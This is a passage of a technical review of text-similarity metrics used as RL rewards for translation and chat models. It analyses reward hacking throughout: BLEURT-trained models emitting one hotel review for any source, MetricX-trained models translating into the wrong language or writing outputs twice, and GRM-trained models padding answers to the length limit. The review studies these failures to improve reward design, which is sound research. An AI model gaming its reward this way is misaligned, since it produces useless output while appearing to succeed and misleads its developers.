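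SimiLe's advantage over BLEU as a reward probably came more from having fewer ties than from its correlation, which was only 0.03 to 0.05 higher. Among eight candidate translations for a German sentence, SimiLe gave different scores to 99.0% of pairs and BLEU to 85.1%. When two candidates have the same score, training has no basis for preferring either. This may also explain why, for all four languages, training on SimiLe raised BLEU more than training on BLEU did. METEOR had the highest correlation, but Wieting and colleagues did not train on it, so the experiment cannot show whether the metric with the highest correlation would also have been the best reward.

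Compared with the BLEU models, the SimiLe models improved most on the words that carry the most weight in the embedding. They were better at producing the right numbers, symbols and nouns, but hardly any better with words such as "the" and "a". Earlier work had found that this kind of averaging gives longer vectors to words that carry more meaning, so leaving out a name lowers the similarity score more than leaving out an article. Taken too far, this emphasis on meaningful words leads to outputs such as "There are no Dr. Caglar" for a sentence that introduces a quotation from him. Of the three models, only the SimiLe one included the name, but the translators gave its sentence a 0.

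Yasui, Tsuruoka and Nagata (2019) had a similar problem with sentence endings in *Using Semantic Similarity as Reward for Reinforcement Learning in Sentence Generation*. They trained a German–English translation model with a reward from a BERT network that had learned to predict human judgments of sentence similarity. BLEU rose on all four test sets, but some outputs did not end properly, even where the starting model had written a complete sentence. The scoring code removed the end-of-sentence token before passing the text to BERT, so the reward did not depend on whether the model had produced it. Yasui and colleagues collected no human ratings of the translations.

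### BLEURT's universal translations

BLEURT also compares an output with a reference, but it uses a BERT network that processes the two texts together and outputs a single number, rather than computing a cosine. Its developers trained it to predict human ratings, which makes it a much better metric than BLEU on ordinary translations. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, compared 20 metrics with ratings, mostly by professional translators, in 201 tests. BLEURT-20 had an average rank of 1.91, compared with 3.88 for BERTScore and 5.31 for BLEU, which came second to last. In their subtitle, they advise researchers to stop using BLEU because neural metrics are "better and more robust", meaning that they work across different kinds of text and on deliberately difficult examples.

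In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the same version of BLEURT as a reward. They trained translation models between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions, then fine-tuned each model separately on several metrics. Each source sentence had 12 candidate translations, and the main runs used minimum risk training without a supervised objective. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward and measured how the other metrics had changed.

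The English–German model started with a BLEU of 28.4. Training on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% and reduced its BLEU to zero. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same short German text, which praises a hotel's location and helpful staff and includes the nonsense word "hilfehilfsbereit". For another 386, it produced the same text with one letter capitalized differently. The two versions make up 36% of the outputs.

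This happens because BLEURT gives the text a high score whatever the reference is. The text scores 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you". Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations, and a model that produces one can get a high reward without using the source sentence.

The collapse depended on the target language. In the table, COMET is another learned metric, which also uses the source sentence. A fall of more than 100% means the score went from positive to negative.

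| Direction | BLEURT reward: change in BLEURT | BLEURT reward: change in BLEU | BLEURT reward: change in COMET | BERTScore reward: change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% | +0.7% |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349% | +0.3% |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% | −0.7% |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% | 0.0% |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% | +0.4% |
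| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% | −1.8% |

When the target language was English, training on BLEURT lowered BLEU by at most 7% and raised COMET. BLEURT rose by far the most in the runs that collapsed worst. A developer who watched only the reward would have judged the English–Chinese run the most successful of the six.

Training on BERTScore stayed stable in every translation direction. BERTScore uses the same kind of network as BLEURT, so the difference probably lies in how the two compare texts. BERTScore matches them token by token, and most words in a news report have no close match in a hotel review. But training on BERTScore also had little effect. The score rose by less than 1% in every direction and peaked after 50 to 300 training steps, while BLEURT was still rising after 5,750 steps on English–German. Yan and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their results show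 that training on BERTScore did no obvious damage, but not that it improved the translations.

### Proposed causes and tested repairs

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the English–German training corpus, which contains many hotel reviews with nearly the same meaning, such as "The room was clean and comfortable." A model that has seen a sentence many times can easily produce it again, even for an unrelated source. They suspect that BLEURT scored these sentences too highly also because of its training data, which came partly from translation corpora and to which its developers had added a large amount of artificial data. They did not test this by retraining BLEURT without the reviews.

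They also blame the design of the metric. A score for a whole sentence need not depend on any particular word, so translations can drift from the details of the source during training without losing reward. BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to a text, failed more widely than BLEURT, collapsing in five of the six directions, including two into English. The German–English output it scored highest was the word "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. BARTScore was not trained on human ratings, so such training cannot be the only source of these faults.

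Both repairs that Yan and colleagues tested, on English–German only, bring individual words back into the objective. The first mixes minimum risk training with the ordinary supervised loss, which checks every token against the reference:

L = λ × L_risk + (1 − λ) × L_supervised

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore remained steady while the learned metrics rose. Wieting and colleagues gave the risk term a weight of 0.6 to 0.8, so SimiLe had this protection from the start. The two studies therefore do not show that a cosine is safer than BLEURT. Comparing BLEURT with BERTScore within Yan and colleagues' experiment is fairer, because both rewards had the same models, data and training method.

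The second repair adds either BERTScore or COMET to the BLEURT reward, and with either one the universal translations disappeared. Yan and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the outputs, which is low when a model often produces the same sentence. The entropy was 6.58 bits for the model trained on BLEURT alone, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 96 sentences. With either combination it was 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so practically every output was different. Adding COMET also raised the COMET score by about 14.5%, but this is weak evidence of better translations because COMET was half of the reward.

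### Correlation did not predict which reward would survive

In late 2022, a developer choosing a reward by its agreement with human ratings would have picked BLEURT first, BERTScore second and BLEU last. But on English–German, one of the language pairs on which Freitag and colleagues had tested the metrics, training with BLEURT as the reward made the model collapse, while training with BERTScore or BLEU did not.

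UniTE, another learned metric, had an average rank of 1.86 for correlation with human ratings, almost the same as BLEURT's, but training on it did not produce universal translations. It did lower BLEU by 32% to 39% on English–German, depending on whether UniTE also read the source sentence. Without human ratings of the trained model's output, it is unclear how much of that loss came from worse translations and how much from different wording. Correlation was little help in predicting which metric would fail, because none of the rated systems translated news as hotel reviews. Scoring one irrelevant text against many references would have exposed the fault.

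Choosing among finished translations did not expose the problem with universal translations. Freitag and colleagues sampled 256 translations of each sentence and used BLEURT to select one by comparing the candidates with each other. Translators then counted and weighted the errors. For English–German, the selected translations had an error score of 1.11, which placed them eighth among 16 sets of translations, two of them human. Selection by BLEU did a little better, at 0.96. The candidates came from an ordinary model that training had not pushed towards universal translations, so there were none for BLEURT to select.

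### The same problem in 2025 and 2026

Newer metrics and larger models have not removed the problem. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train LLaMAX, an eight-billion-parameter translation model, with MetricX-24 scores as the reward. They chose MetricX-24, which they describe as the state-of-the-art metric for judging a translation without a reference, for its agreement with human ratings. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. For translations from seven representative languages, spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words, fell from 15.73 to 1.47.

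MetricX receives only the source sentence and the translation, not the language the user asked for. Liu and colleagues give the example of an English sentence that the model should have translated into Chinese. On a scale from −25 to 0, a Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. A much smaller model exploited the reward differently, by writing every translation twice. MetricX can also take a reference translation as input, and it apparently processed the second copy as one. These runs used GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model, at a low setting, but it did not prevent the failures.

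Liu and colleagues repaired the reward in two steps. They first gave any output in the wrong language the minimum score of −25, which cut wrong-language outputs to about 4% and raised xCOMET, a learned metric, from 65.7 to 70.8. But spBLEU was only 12.4, still below the starting model's score, because the new model padded its translations with extra material. They then added a word-alignment score, which uses embeddings to match each source word with a word in the translation and penalizes unmatched words on either side. With both changes, spBLEU reached 18.1 and xCOMET 70.3. Embedding similarity served here as the safeguard for a learned metric, through an alignment score that resembles BERTScore but compares the translation with the source.

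A near-perfect result in a check before training can also mislead. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's translations of video subtitles from those of the weaker model they wanted to improve, and it was right 99.5% of the time. When they trained the weaker model on this reward with GRPO, the reward kept rising, but the results were worse than those of ordinary supervised training on the same texts. The model had begun to translate things that nobody in the video had said. The 99.5% measured only how easily the reward model could tell the two systems apart, and the weaker model's outputs changed as soon as training began. To fix this, the team retrained the reward model on the latest outputs after each round and had it predict BLEU too.

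Many developers now combine a learned metric with word overlap from the start. Word overlap is a poor measure of quality, but a hotel review or a translation into the wrong language cannot score well on it. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) defines a reward that adds BLEU to COMETKiwi, a learned metric that needs no reference translation. *PEGRL* (2026) pairs COMETKiwi with BLEU or chrF++, which counts shared sequences of letters and words. It also penalizes excessively long outputs, much as SimiLe did. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, gives equal weight to chrF++ and MetricX and penalizes drift from the starting model.

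Developers who use a combined reward must still decide how to judge the trained model. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, studied what happens to a metric after developers use it to choose training data or translations. When they selected the best of 20 English–Chinese translations by COMET, the average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4 while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. Other learned metrics can share the distortion because they have similar designs and training data. In the 2024 WMT competition, a system that selected its translations with COMET ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reported a similar gap for a different system, which led the automatic rankings in all but one language pair but did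 considerably worse with human raters. Yan and colleagues judged their repairs largely by COMET and UniTE, so their results may overstate how much the translations improved.

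## Chat and long-form answers: two 2025 studies that disagree

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found that BLEU and BERTScore matched users' votes on the better of two chatbot answers nearly as often as large reward models did. The models they then trained on BLEU improved. These results are surprising because two good answers to a request for advice or a short story may have little in common, while two good translations of a sentence share most of their meaning, so similarity to a reference should be a less accurate reward for chat than for translation. Yapei Chang also co-wrote *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which instead called ROUGE and BERTScore unreliable rewards for long answers and proposed a learned score named PrefBERT.

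### Agreement with 889 votes

Chang and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, where a user writes a prompt, reads two chatbots' answers and picks one. They dropped ties and any conversation whose prompt or answers had fewer than 10 words or more than 512 tokens. Sampling and further filtering left 889 prompts. The Arena has no reference answers, so the researchers had nine language models write one for every prompt. A score agreed with the user's vote if it was higher for the chosen answer.

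| Score | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

With one reference answer from Claude, BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. A combination of BLEU and a reward model agreed with users more often than either did alone.

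Chang and colleagues report 75.6% for the larger reward model in their introduction but 77.6% in their results. The 77.6% figure is probably right, because it appears beside the other measured values and because 75.6% would put the larger model below the smaller one, which ranks lower on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With that figure, BLEU is 3.4 points behind the larger model, not 1.4. If BLEU and the larger model disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the margin of error for that gap is about 3.3 points, so BLEU is probably a little worse.

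The length baseline matters more for interpreting BLEU's 74.2%. A rule that uses only length scores 65.1%, which beats guessing by 15 points, compared with 24 for BLEU. Under the jointly normal formula, 65.1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46, close to the popular 0.50 cut-off.

BLEU measures more than length. Neither its word overlap nor its penalty for short outputs reached high agreement alone. One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The answer with the higher BLEU score had the same language headings as the reference and the same figure, 6.1 billion. But Chang and colleagues do not report agreement for pairs of similar length, which would show how accurate BLEU is when length can't help.

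Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so differences between prompts cannot inflate the agreement as they inflate a pooled correlation. The pairs are still easier to rank than the ones GRPO has to rank, because the answers come from different chatbots, some much stronger than others, and every pair has a clear winner once ties are removed. None of the answers came from the models that Chang and colleagues later trained.

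### A weak author or a long reference

The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote references so poor that BLEU did worse with them than the length rule did. A bad reference can therefore make a similarity score less useful than a word count, even if the same score would perform nearly as well as a reward model with a better reference.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models in the group, but its references led to lower agreement than Claude's. Its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, BLEU's agreement tended to be lower when the gap in length between references and answers was larger (correlation −0.78). Chang and colleagues suggest that longer texts contain more unmatched word sequences, which obscure the useful matches.

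BLEU's penalty for short outputs is another possible explanation. When an output of c tokens is shorter than its reference of r tokens, BLEU multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c). If the reference is 4.5 times as long as the output, this factor is 0.030, and making the output 10% longer raises it by half. If the reference is 1.6 times as long, the same change raises it by only 16%. With Gemini's references, BLEU probably gives results close to those of the length rule. Cosine similarity has no such penalty, so a developer cannot assume that long references would affect it as much.

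Using several references helped, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their number from that of their quality. The set of two came from Gemini and DeepSeek-V3. Only the sets of four and larger included Claude's reference, which gave over 72% when used alone. The other four references in the set of five therefore added at most about two points.

BLEU's performance also depended on the subject of the prompt. On about 18,000 Arena conversations, with Claude's answers as references, it came closest to the reward models in writing and code. It did poorly in mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same result can be written in many ways, such as "0.5" and "one half", which share no words. BLEU's tokenization also handles equations badly.

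### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO. Two were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in following instructions. The third, Llama-3.1-8B, was so weak at chat that they first fine-tuned it on 50,000 examples. The prompts and reference answers came from Tulu 3, a public collection. People had written about 45% of the answers used in the study, and language models had written the rest. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, the researchers selected the 5,000 for which the starting model's answer had the lowest BLEU score. GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt.

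The table gives averages over four benchmarks, all graded by GPT-4.1 mini. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly to reproduce the references.

| Starting model | Before training | Supervised, one pass | Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | GRPO on BLEU | GRPO on 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
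| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Random rewards did not meaningfully improve Qwen2.5-7B, so its gain under BLEU depended on what BLEU measures. BLEU also came close to the reward model, and the version used in the experiments took about an eighth of the time to compute. A faster version, recommended for future work, takes about a fiftieth. GRPO made 1,250 updates, several times as many as one pass of supervised training. With equal numbers of updates, supervised training did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. A developer who already has good references might therefore do as well by training on them directly.

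The choice of prompts had a large effect. In smaller runs on 1,000 prompts each, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 with the lowest-BLEU prompts and 40.7 with random ones, but fell to 33.4, slightly below its starting score, with the highest-BLEU prompts. Low-BLEU prompts probably include many that the base model answered with something irrelevant. Asked for headlines about renewable energy, for example, it wrote about baskets of fruit and added program code and Korean text. Almost any reference can help correct such an answer. The reward model did equally well whether BLEU or the reward model itself had selected the prompts.

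BERTScore had passed the check as well as BLEU, but Chang and colleagues lacked the computing time to include it in the main runs and trained on it only in one of the smaller runs. With five references per prompt, BERTScore and BLEU both reached 44.2, against 44.1 for the reward model. The combination of BLEU and the reward model, which had the highest agreement with human ratings in the check, scored lower, at 43.9.

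They also trained on references from five language models to see whether higher agreement in the check led to better results. The correlation was 0.34, which they call moderately strong. With only five points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.94, so the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive.

The Gemini run is more informative than the coefficient. BLEU with Gemini's references had agreed with 69.5% of votes, more than the length rule did, but training on it raised the model's average only from 34.3 to 34.6. The model's score on ArenaHard v1, a benchmark of difficult prompts, fell from 16.2 to 10.1. The other four sets of references, including those from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gave averages between 41.2 and 42.9. Length may again be the reason. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512 during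 training, so it could always increase its reward by writing up to the limit.

Two of the study's authors, who had not seen any outputs before, compared answers to 120 prompts from two final Qwen2.5-7B models, one trained with BLEU as the reward and the other with a reward model. They did not know which model had written which answer, and they could declare a tie. One judged the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that the two models are equally good, but these figures count every tie in BLEU's favor. The second annotator preferred the other model's answer in the remaining 47.5% of cases, so if more than 5% of that annotator's judgments were ties, the BLEU model lost more often than it won. On the 63 pairs where both annotators named a winner, Cohen's kappa was only 0.34. Neither annotator compared the BLEU model with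 the base model or the supervised one, so those comparisons depend on GPT-4.1 mini.

The BLEU model did slightly better when graded by an automatic fact-checker, which splits answers into claims and searches the web for support. On questions about history, it scored 54.2, compared with 50.5 for the reward-model version and 51.4 for the supervised one. On short questions about recent facts, the BLEU and reward-model versions scored almost the same. This is some evidence that the BLEU model did not just learn to copy phrases.

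### PrefBERT and the case against BERTScore

PrefBERT is trained to predict ratings, as the 2019 reward for news summaries was, but it also takes a reference as input. It passes the reference and the answer together through ModernBERT, a network with 150 million parameters, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues trained it on about 19,000 examples from two collections, Prometheus and MOCHA. Each example has a reference, an answer and a rating from 1 to 5, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. The Prometheus answers are mostly longer than 150 tokens and are rated for qualities such as emotional intelligence, while the MOCHA answers are shorter and are rated for correctness.

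Li and colleagues state that ROUGE and BERTScore correlate poorly with human preferences on long answers. They cite earlier studies for this and report no correlation of their own for those two scores or for PrefBERT. Their direct evidence is an example. An undated draft of the study, *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization* by Liang, Li and colleagues, gives the example with its scores. The prompt asks for a 66-word text supporting a petition to save the television series *The Exorcist*. One model wrote 688 words arguing that the request made no sense, and another wrote a suitable appeal in 58 words.

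| Answer | Human rating | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | PrefBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 688 words | 1 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 58 words | 4 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of two, a score gap of 0.02 has the same effect as one of 0.37. The order of the scores therefore matters more than the small gaps that lead Liang and colleagues to object that BERTScore and ROUGE fail to distinguish the two answers. ROUGE-L ranks the two answers correctly and BERTScore does not, but one pair cannot show how often either metric gets the order right.

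The training experiment is stronger evidence. Li and colleagues used about 29,500 prompts from three sources. ELI5 contains questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Alpaca's answers come from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. LongForm pairs documents such as web pages with instructions that a language model wrote to match them. They started with the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, which, unlike base models, already follow instructions well. They trained each with GRPO on one of four rewards: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, PrefBERT or GRM, a 3-billion-parameter reward model that scores answers without a reference. GRPO compared four answers to each prompt.

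GPT-4 then rated the answers to new prompts from 1 to 5. For the 3-billion-parameter models, four of the authors also rated a sample without seeing the models' names.

| Model | GPT-4's average rating | Human average, as reported | Human average, recomputed from the three data sets | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for comparison | 4.13 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 220 |
| 3B trained on PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 3.55 | 258 |
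| 3B trained on ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.20 | 182 |
| 3B trained on BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 3.18 | 180 |
| 3B before training | 3.59 | 3.21 | 3.27 | 194 |
| 3B trained on GRM | 3.99 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 710 |
| 3B with supervised fine-tuning | 2.59 | 1.93 | 2.07 | 146 |

BERTScore training slightly lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's GPT-4 rating. The smaller model's rating fell much more, from 3.21 to 2.47, and the share of its answers rated 4 or 5 fell from 39% to 6.5%. PrefBERT training raised the smaller model's rating to 3.74.

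We can't tell from the human ratings whether BERTScore training harmed the larger model. PrefBERT's reported overall average is 3.36, which is lower than its average on each of the three data sets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). That is impossible if all four averages come from the same ratings. When the averages are recomputed with equal weight for each data set, the ROUGE-L and BERTScore models drop from just above the starting model to just below it.

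The sample may also be smaller than the stated 150 prompts. The shares of answers rated 4 or 5 include 13.41%, 37.80% and 41.46%, which match 11, 31 and 34 out of 82 but no whole number out of 150. With 82 prompts, if single ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between two models' averages would have a standard error of about 0.16. BERTScore's gain of 0.02 or loss of 0.09 is too small to interpret. PrefBERT's lead over BERTScore, between 0.13 and 0.37 points, is more likely to be real.

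GRM's result is clearer, and it makes both studies' automatic evaluations less credible. GPT-4 rated the GRM model highest of the trained models, while people placed it second to last. By step 60 of training, the GRM model was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Chang and colleagues relied on a language-model judge for most of their results, but a preference for length cannot explain all of them. Their supervised Qwen2.5-7B model, after one pass, wrote the longest answers, averaging 947 tokens, but scored lower than the BLEU model, whose answers averaged 686.

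Training with PrefBERT increased the average answer length by a third and raised the share of answers with headings, lists or similar formatting from 29% to 81%. Annotators often found such answers more readable. In one example, when asked who Jagadeesh Kanna is, the PrefBERT model described the founder of an online furniture shop, the starting model an actor in Malayalam films, and the 72-billion-parameter model an actor in Kannada films. Li and colleagues praise the PrefBERT answer for its depth and context but do not say whether any of the three answers is true.

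### Why the results differ

Answer length explains little of the disagreement, although Li and colleagues emphasize it. Their reference answers average 185 words, well within the 512-token limit of the Arena check. After training, the BLEU model in the other study wrote much longer answers than Li and colleagues' BERTScore model.

The references differ much more. Chang and colleagues used answers from strong language models as references in their check and a carefully assembled collection in training. ELI5's references are casual Reddit comments, some of which are wrong. GPT-4's ratings of the 1.5-billion-parameter models show where training on BERTScore did the most damage.

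| 1.5B model | ELI5 | LongForm | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.61 | 2.26 | 3.44 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.18 | 2.15 | 3.33 |
| Trained on BERTScore | 2.34 | 1.86 | 3.05 |
| Trained on PrefBERT | 4.10 | 2.96 | 3.89 |

Supervised fine-tuning shows roughly how much a model gains or loses by imitating the references. On ELI5, it lowered the model's ratings by 1.43 points, and training on BERTScore lowered them by 1.27. On the other two data sets, fine-tuning lowered them by about 0.1 points and BERTScore training by about 0.4. On ELI5, BERTScore training apparently made the model write more like the Reddit answers, which were worse than what it already wrote. The 3-billion-parameter model does not show this pattern, since BERTScore training lowered its ratings by about 0.1 on all three data sets.

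Whether a reference is good enough also depends on the model in training. Chang and colleagues' base models had a lot to learn from an ordinary competent answer, and imitating the references improved all three. Li and colleagues started from Qwen models already trained to follow instructions, and imitation made both worse. The Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.2 on Chang and colleagues' benchmarks, higher than any Qwen2.5-7B model they trained. They never tried to improve an instruction-tuned model with BLEU, so their success with it does not contradict the failure of BERTScore in the other study.

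PrefBERT improved the models despite using the same references as BERTScore. It may compare answers with references better, or its scores may depend mostly on polish and formatting and little on the reference. Scoring each answer against the reference for a different prompt would distinguish these possibilities. A developer can use the same baseline for cosine similarity.

Prompt selection made BLEU look better than it would have on ordinary prompts. It accounts for 4.6 of the 11 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained in the smaller run. Li and colleagues did not select prompts by difficulty, and their models probably gave few answers as irrelevant as the one about fruit baskets.

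The two studies also measure agreement differently. Chang and colleagues count correctly ordered pairs, while Li and colleagues use graded ratings and expect clearly different scores for good and bad answers, so the same score can look adequate by one standard and poor by the other. The graded standard is too strict about the spread of scores for GRPO, which rescales them within each group. The pairwise figure from the Arena is too generous because it leaves out ties and compares different chatbots.

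### An experiment to separate the explanations

A developer could repeat Li and colleagues' BERTScore training four times, once for each combination of two reference sets and two starting models. The reference sets would be the original references and references of about the same length written by a strong current language model. The starting models would be the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-3B.

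If poor references caused the failure, BERTScore should improve the Instruct model when used with the new references. If the starting model matters more, the base model should improve even with the original references, while the Instruct model should gain little from either set. The failure may have required both, in which case only the Instruct model with the original references would fail. Repeating the runs on the prompts with the lowest initial BERTScore would measure the effect of prompt selection, and splitting the results by reference length would test Li and colleagues' explanation.

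The check before training should use the same prompts. Each starting model would write four answers per prompt, and people outside the research team would rate them from 1 to 5. Pairwise agreement and the within-prompt correlation would both be calculated from these ratings, with the length rule as a baseline. If BERTScore orders these answers much less accurately than it orders Arena pairs, the Arena check was too easy. If it does equally well on both, the explanation must be something that happens during training. The same people would also need to rate the trained models' answers, because GPT-4's ratings were badly wrong about the GRM model.

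New references would be the cheapest part. Chang and colleagues paid $237 for 50,000 answers from Claude, so at the same price, references for Li and colleagues' 29,500 prompts would cost about $140.

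## Cosine rewards in language-model training since 2025, and what was checked first

Chang and colleagues compared BLEU with users' votes before using it as a reward. Three systems published between September 2025 and May 2026 used the cosine between two embeddings as a reward, and none of their developers reports comparing it with human ratings before or after training. The developers relied on language-model judges, training curves and a small set of graded sentence pairs.

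| | Pappone and colleagues | Plashchinsky | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Explaining answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions | Five short tasks with words and sentences | Translation between Tibetan and Chinese; Tibetan headlines |
| Policy and method | 8 billion parameters, GRPO | GPT-2 with 124 or 774 million parameters, PPO | Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, GRPO |
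| Embedding | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Numberbatch for words, text-embedding-3-large for sentences | CINO, adapted to Chinese–Tibetan sentence pairs |
| Reference | A tutor's explanation | An answer from GPT-4o mini | The translation or headline in the data set |
| Reward for a cosine s | 4 × (s − the output's cosine with an average explanation) | max(0, s) raised to a power α of at least 1 | 0 up to a threshold τ, (s − τ)/(1 − τ) above it |
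| Other reward terms | 1 point each for the right answer, the format and a reasoning block | None | 1 point for not mixing languages; the cosine term counts 1.5 times |

### Explanations for medical-school applicants

Pappone and colleagues subtract a baseline that differs from output to output, so GRPO does not cancel it as it would a constant. A generic explanation loses more because it is close to the average explanation. Suppose one output has a cosine of 0.88 with the reference and 0.86 with the average, while another has 0.86 and 0.78. The plain cosine favors the first, but the adjusted rewards are 0.08 for the first and 0.32 for the second. The subtraction is a sensible guard against outputs that score well on tone and vocabulary alone.

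It also means copying the reference no longer earns the highest possible score. If the reference has a cosine of 0.80 with the average explanation, a copy earns 0.80. An output with a cosine of 0.90 with the reference and 0.60 with the average explanation would earn 1.20. It is unclear whether any sensible explanation has such cosines, and in practice the rewards mostly stayed between 0 and 1.

Before GRPO, the model had trained on textbooks and then on exam questions with tutors' explanations. Three language models (gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5-nano and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model) compared anonymous pairs of explanations for soundness, clarity, completeness and focus. Pappone and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, where the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one should beat the other.

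| Model | Elo rating | Implied win rate of the cosine model against it |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on cosine | 1554.4 | |
| GRPO on cosine and ROUGE-L | 1542.3 | 52% |
| GRPO on ROUGE-L | 1507.1 | 57% |
| Textbook training only | 1503.8 | 57% |
| Textbooks and exam questions, no GRPO | 1484.7 | 60% |
| GRPO on a language-model judge | 1480.6 | 60% |
| Baseline | 1466.8 | 62% |

The gain over the model without GRPO is moderate, and the gap between the top two is too small to show that ROUGE-L did any harm. The cosine reward also made no visible difference to correctness. Accuracy on reasoning questions was 0.581 with the cosine and 0.580 with either ROUGE-L or the judge as the reward. All three runs also had a separate reward for the right answer.

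The judges' ratings are the only evidence that the explanations improved. In Li and colleagues' chat experiment, GPT-4 ranked a model that wrote very long answers far higher than people did. Pappone and colleagues do not report how long their explanations were, so a similar preference for length could have affected these ratings. They acknowledge that a policy could exploit the reward in unforeseen ways. The tutors who wrote the references would have been well qualified to rate a few hundred outputs.

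### GPT-2 and its parent model

Plashchinsky asked the larger "parent" model for one answer to each prompt, then trained GPT-2 to produce outputs close to that answer. The tasks were mixing two colors, naming an antonym, naming a word's category, copying a text exactly, and rewriting a positive sentence as a negative one. In a second run for each task, the reward was 1 for a correct output and 0 for anything else.

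Across 100,000 training episodes, the right-or-wrong reward stayed near zero in all five tasks. The cosine reward rose to 0.7–0.8 for antonyms, 0.35–0.5 for categories, and 0.6–0.8 for copying. Plashchinsky concludes that the cosine reward gives smoother and more stable learning.

But each curve shows the run's own reward, so the two are not comparable. A right-or-wrong average near zero means that correct answers were rare, but a cosine average of 0.7 can occur even when they are rare, especially for antonyms, which embeddings often place close together. In the copying task, an exact copy scores 1 whatever the value of α, so an average of 0.7 could come from many exact copies and some failures, or from no exact copies at all. Plashchinsky already had a program that checked for correct answers, and running it on the outputs of the cosine-trained models would have shown how many were correct,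 without human raters.

The result for rewriting sentences is more worrying. The reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the entropy of the policy's outputs fell almost to zero. Plashchinsky interprets this as GPT-2 finding a family of negative rewrites that scored well and repeating them. Those rewrites could be competent, or they could be a stock complaint that ignores the prompt, like BLEURT's hotel review. The training omitted PPO's usual limit on the size of each change, and its weak KL penalty compared each policy only with the one just before it, so many small steps could take the policy far from where it started.

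Plashchinsky lists the lack of human evaluation among the study's limitations. Another is that GPT-2, which learns by imitating its parent, cannot systematically outscore the parent on this reward and will learn the parent's mistakes.

### Tibetan, with a threshold inside the reward

Zhang and colleagues came closest to checking the reward before training. They assembled a small set of sentence pairs with different degrees of equivalence in meaning and found that the cosine followed those degrees, but they report neither the size of the set nor a correlation. Such a set can show that the encoder separates paraphrases from looser matches, but not that the cosine correctly ranks eight translations from the same model, as GRPO requires.

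They first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples, a "cold start" that taught it to write usable Tibetan. They then trained one model with GRPO, using the cosine as the reward, and a separate model with ordinary supervised training on all the data. GPT-5.2 compared the two models' outputs, and a Chinese reading test measured how much of its earlier ability each model had kept.

| | Cold start | GRPO on cosine | Full supervised training |
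|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: BLEU, from 0 to 1 | 0.395 | 0.452 | 0.601 |
| Translation: average cosine | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Translation: preferred by GPT-5.2 | | 33.5% | 59.2% |
| Translation: Chinese reading score | | 47.0 | 41.8 |
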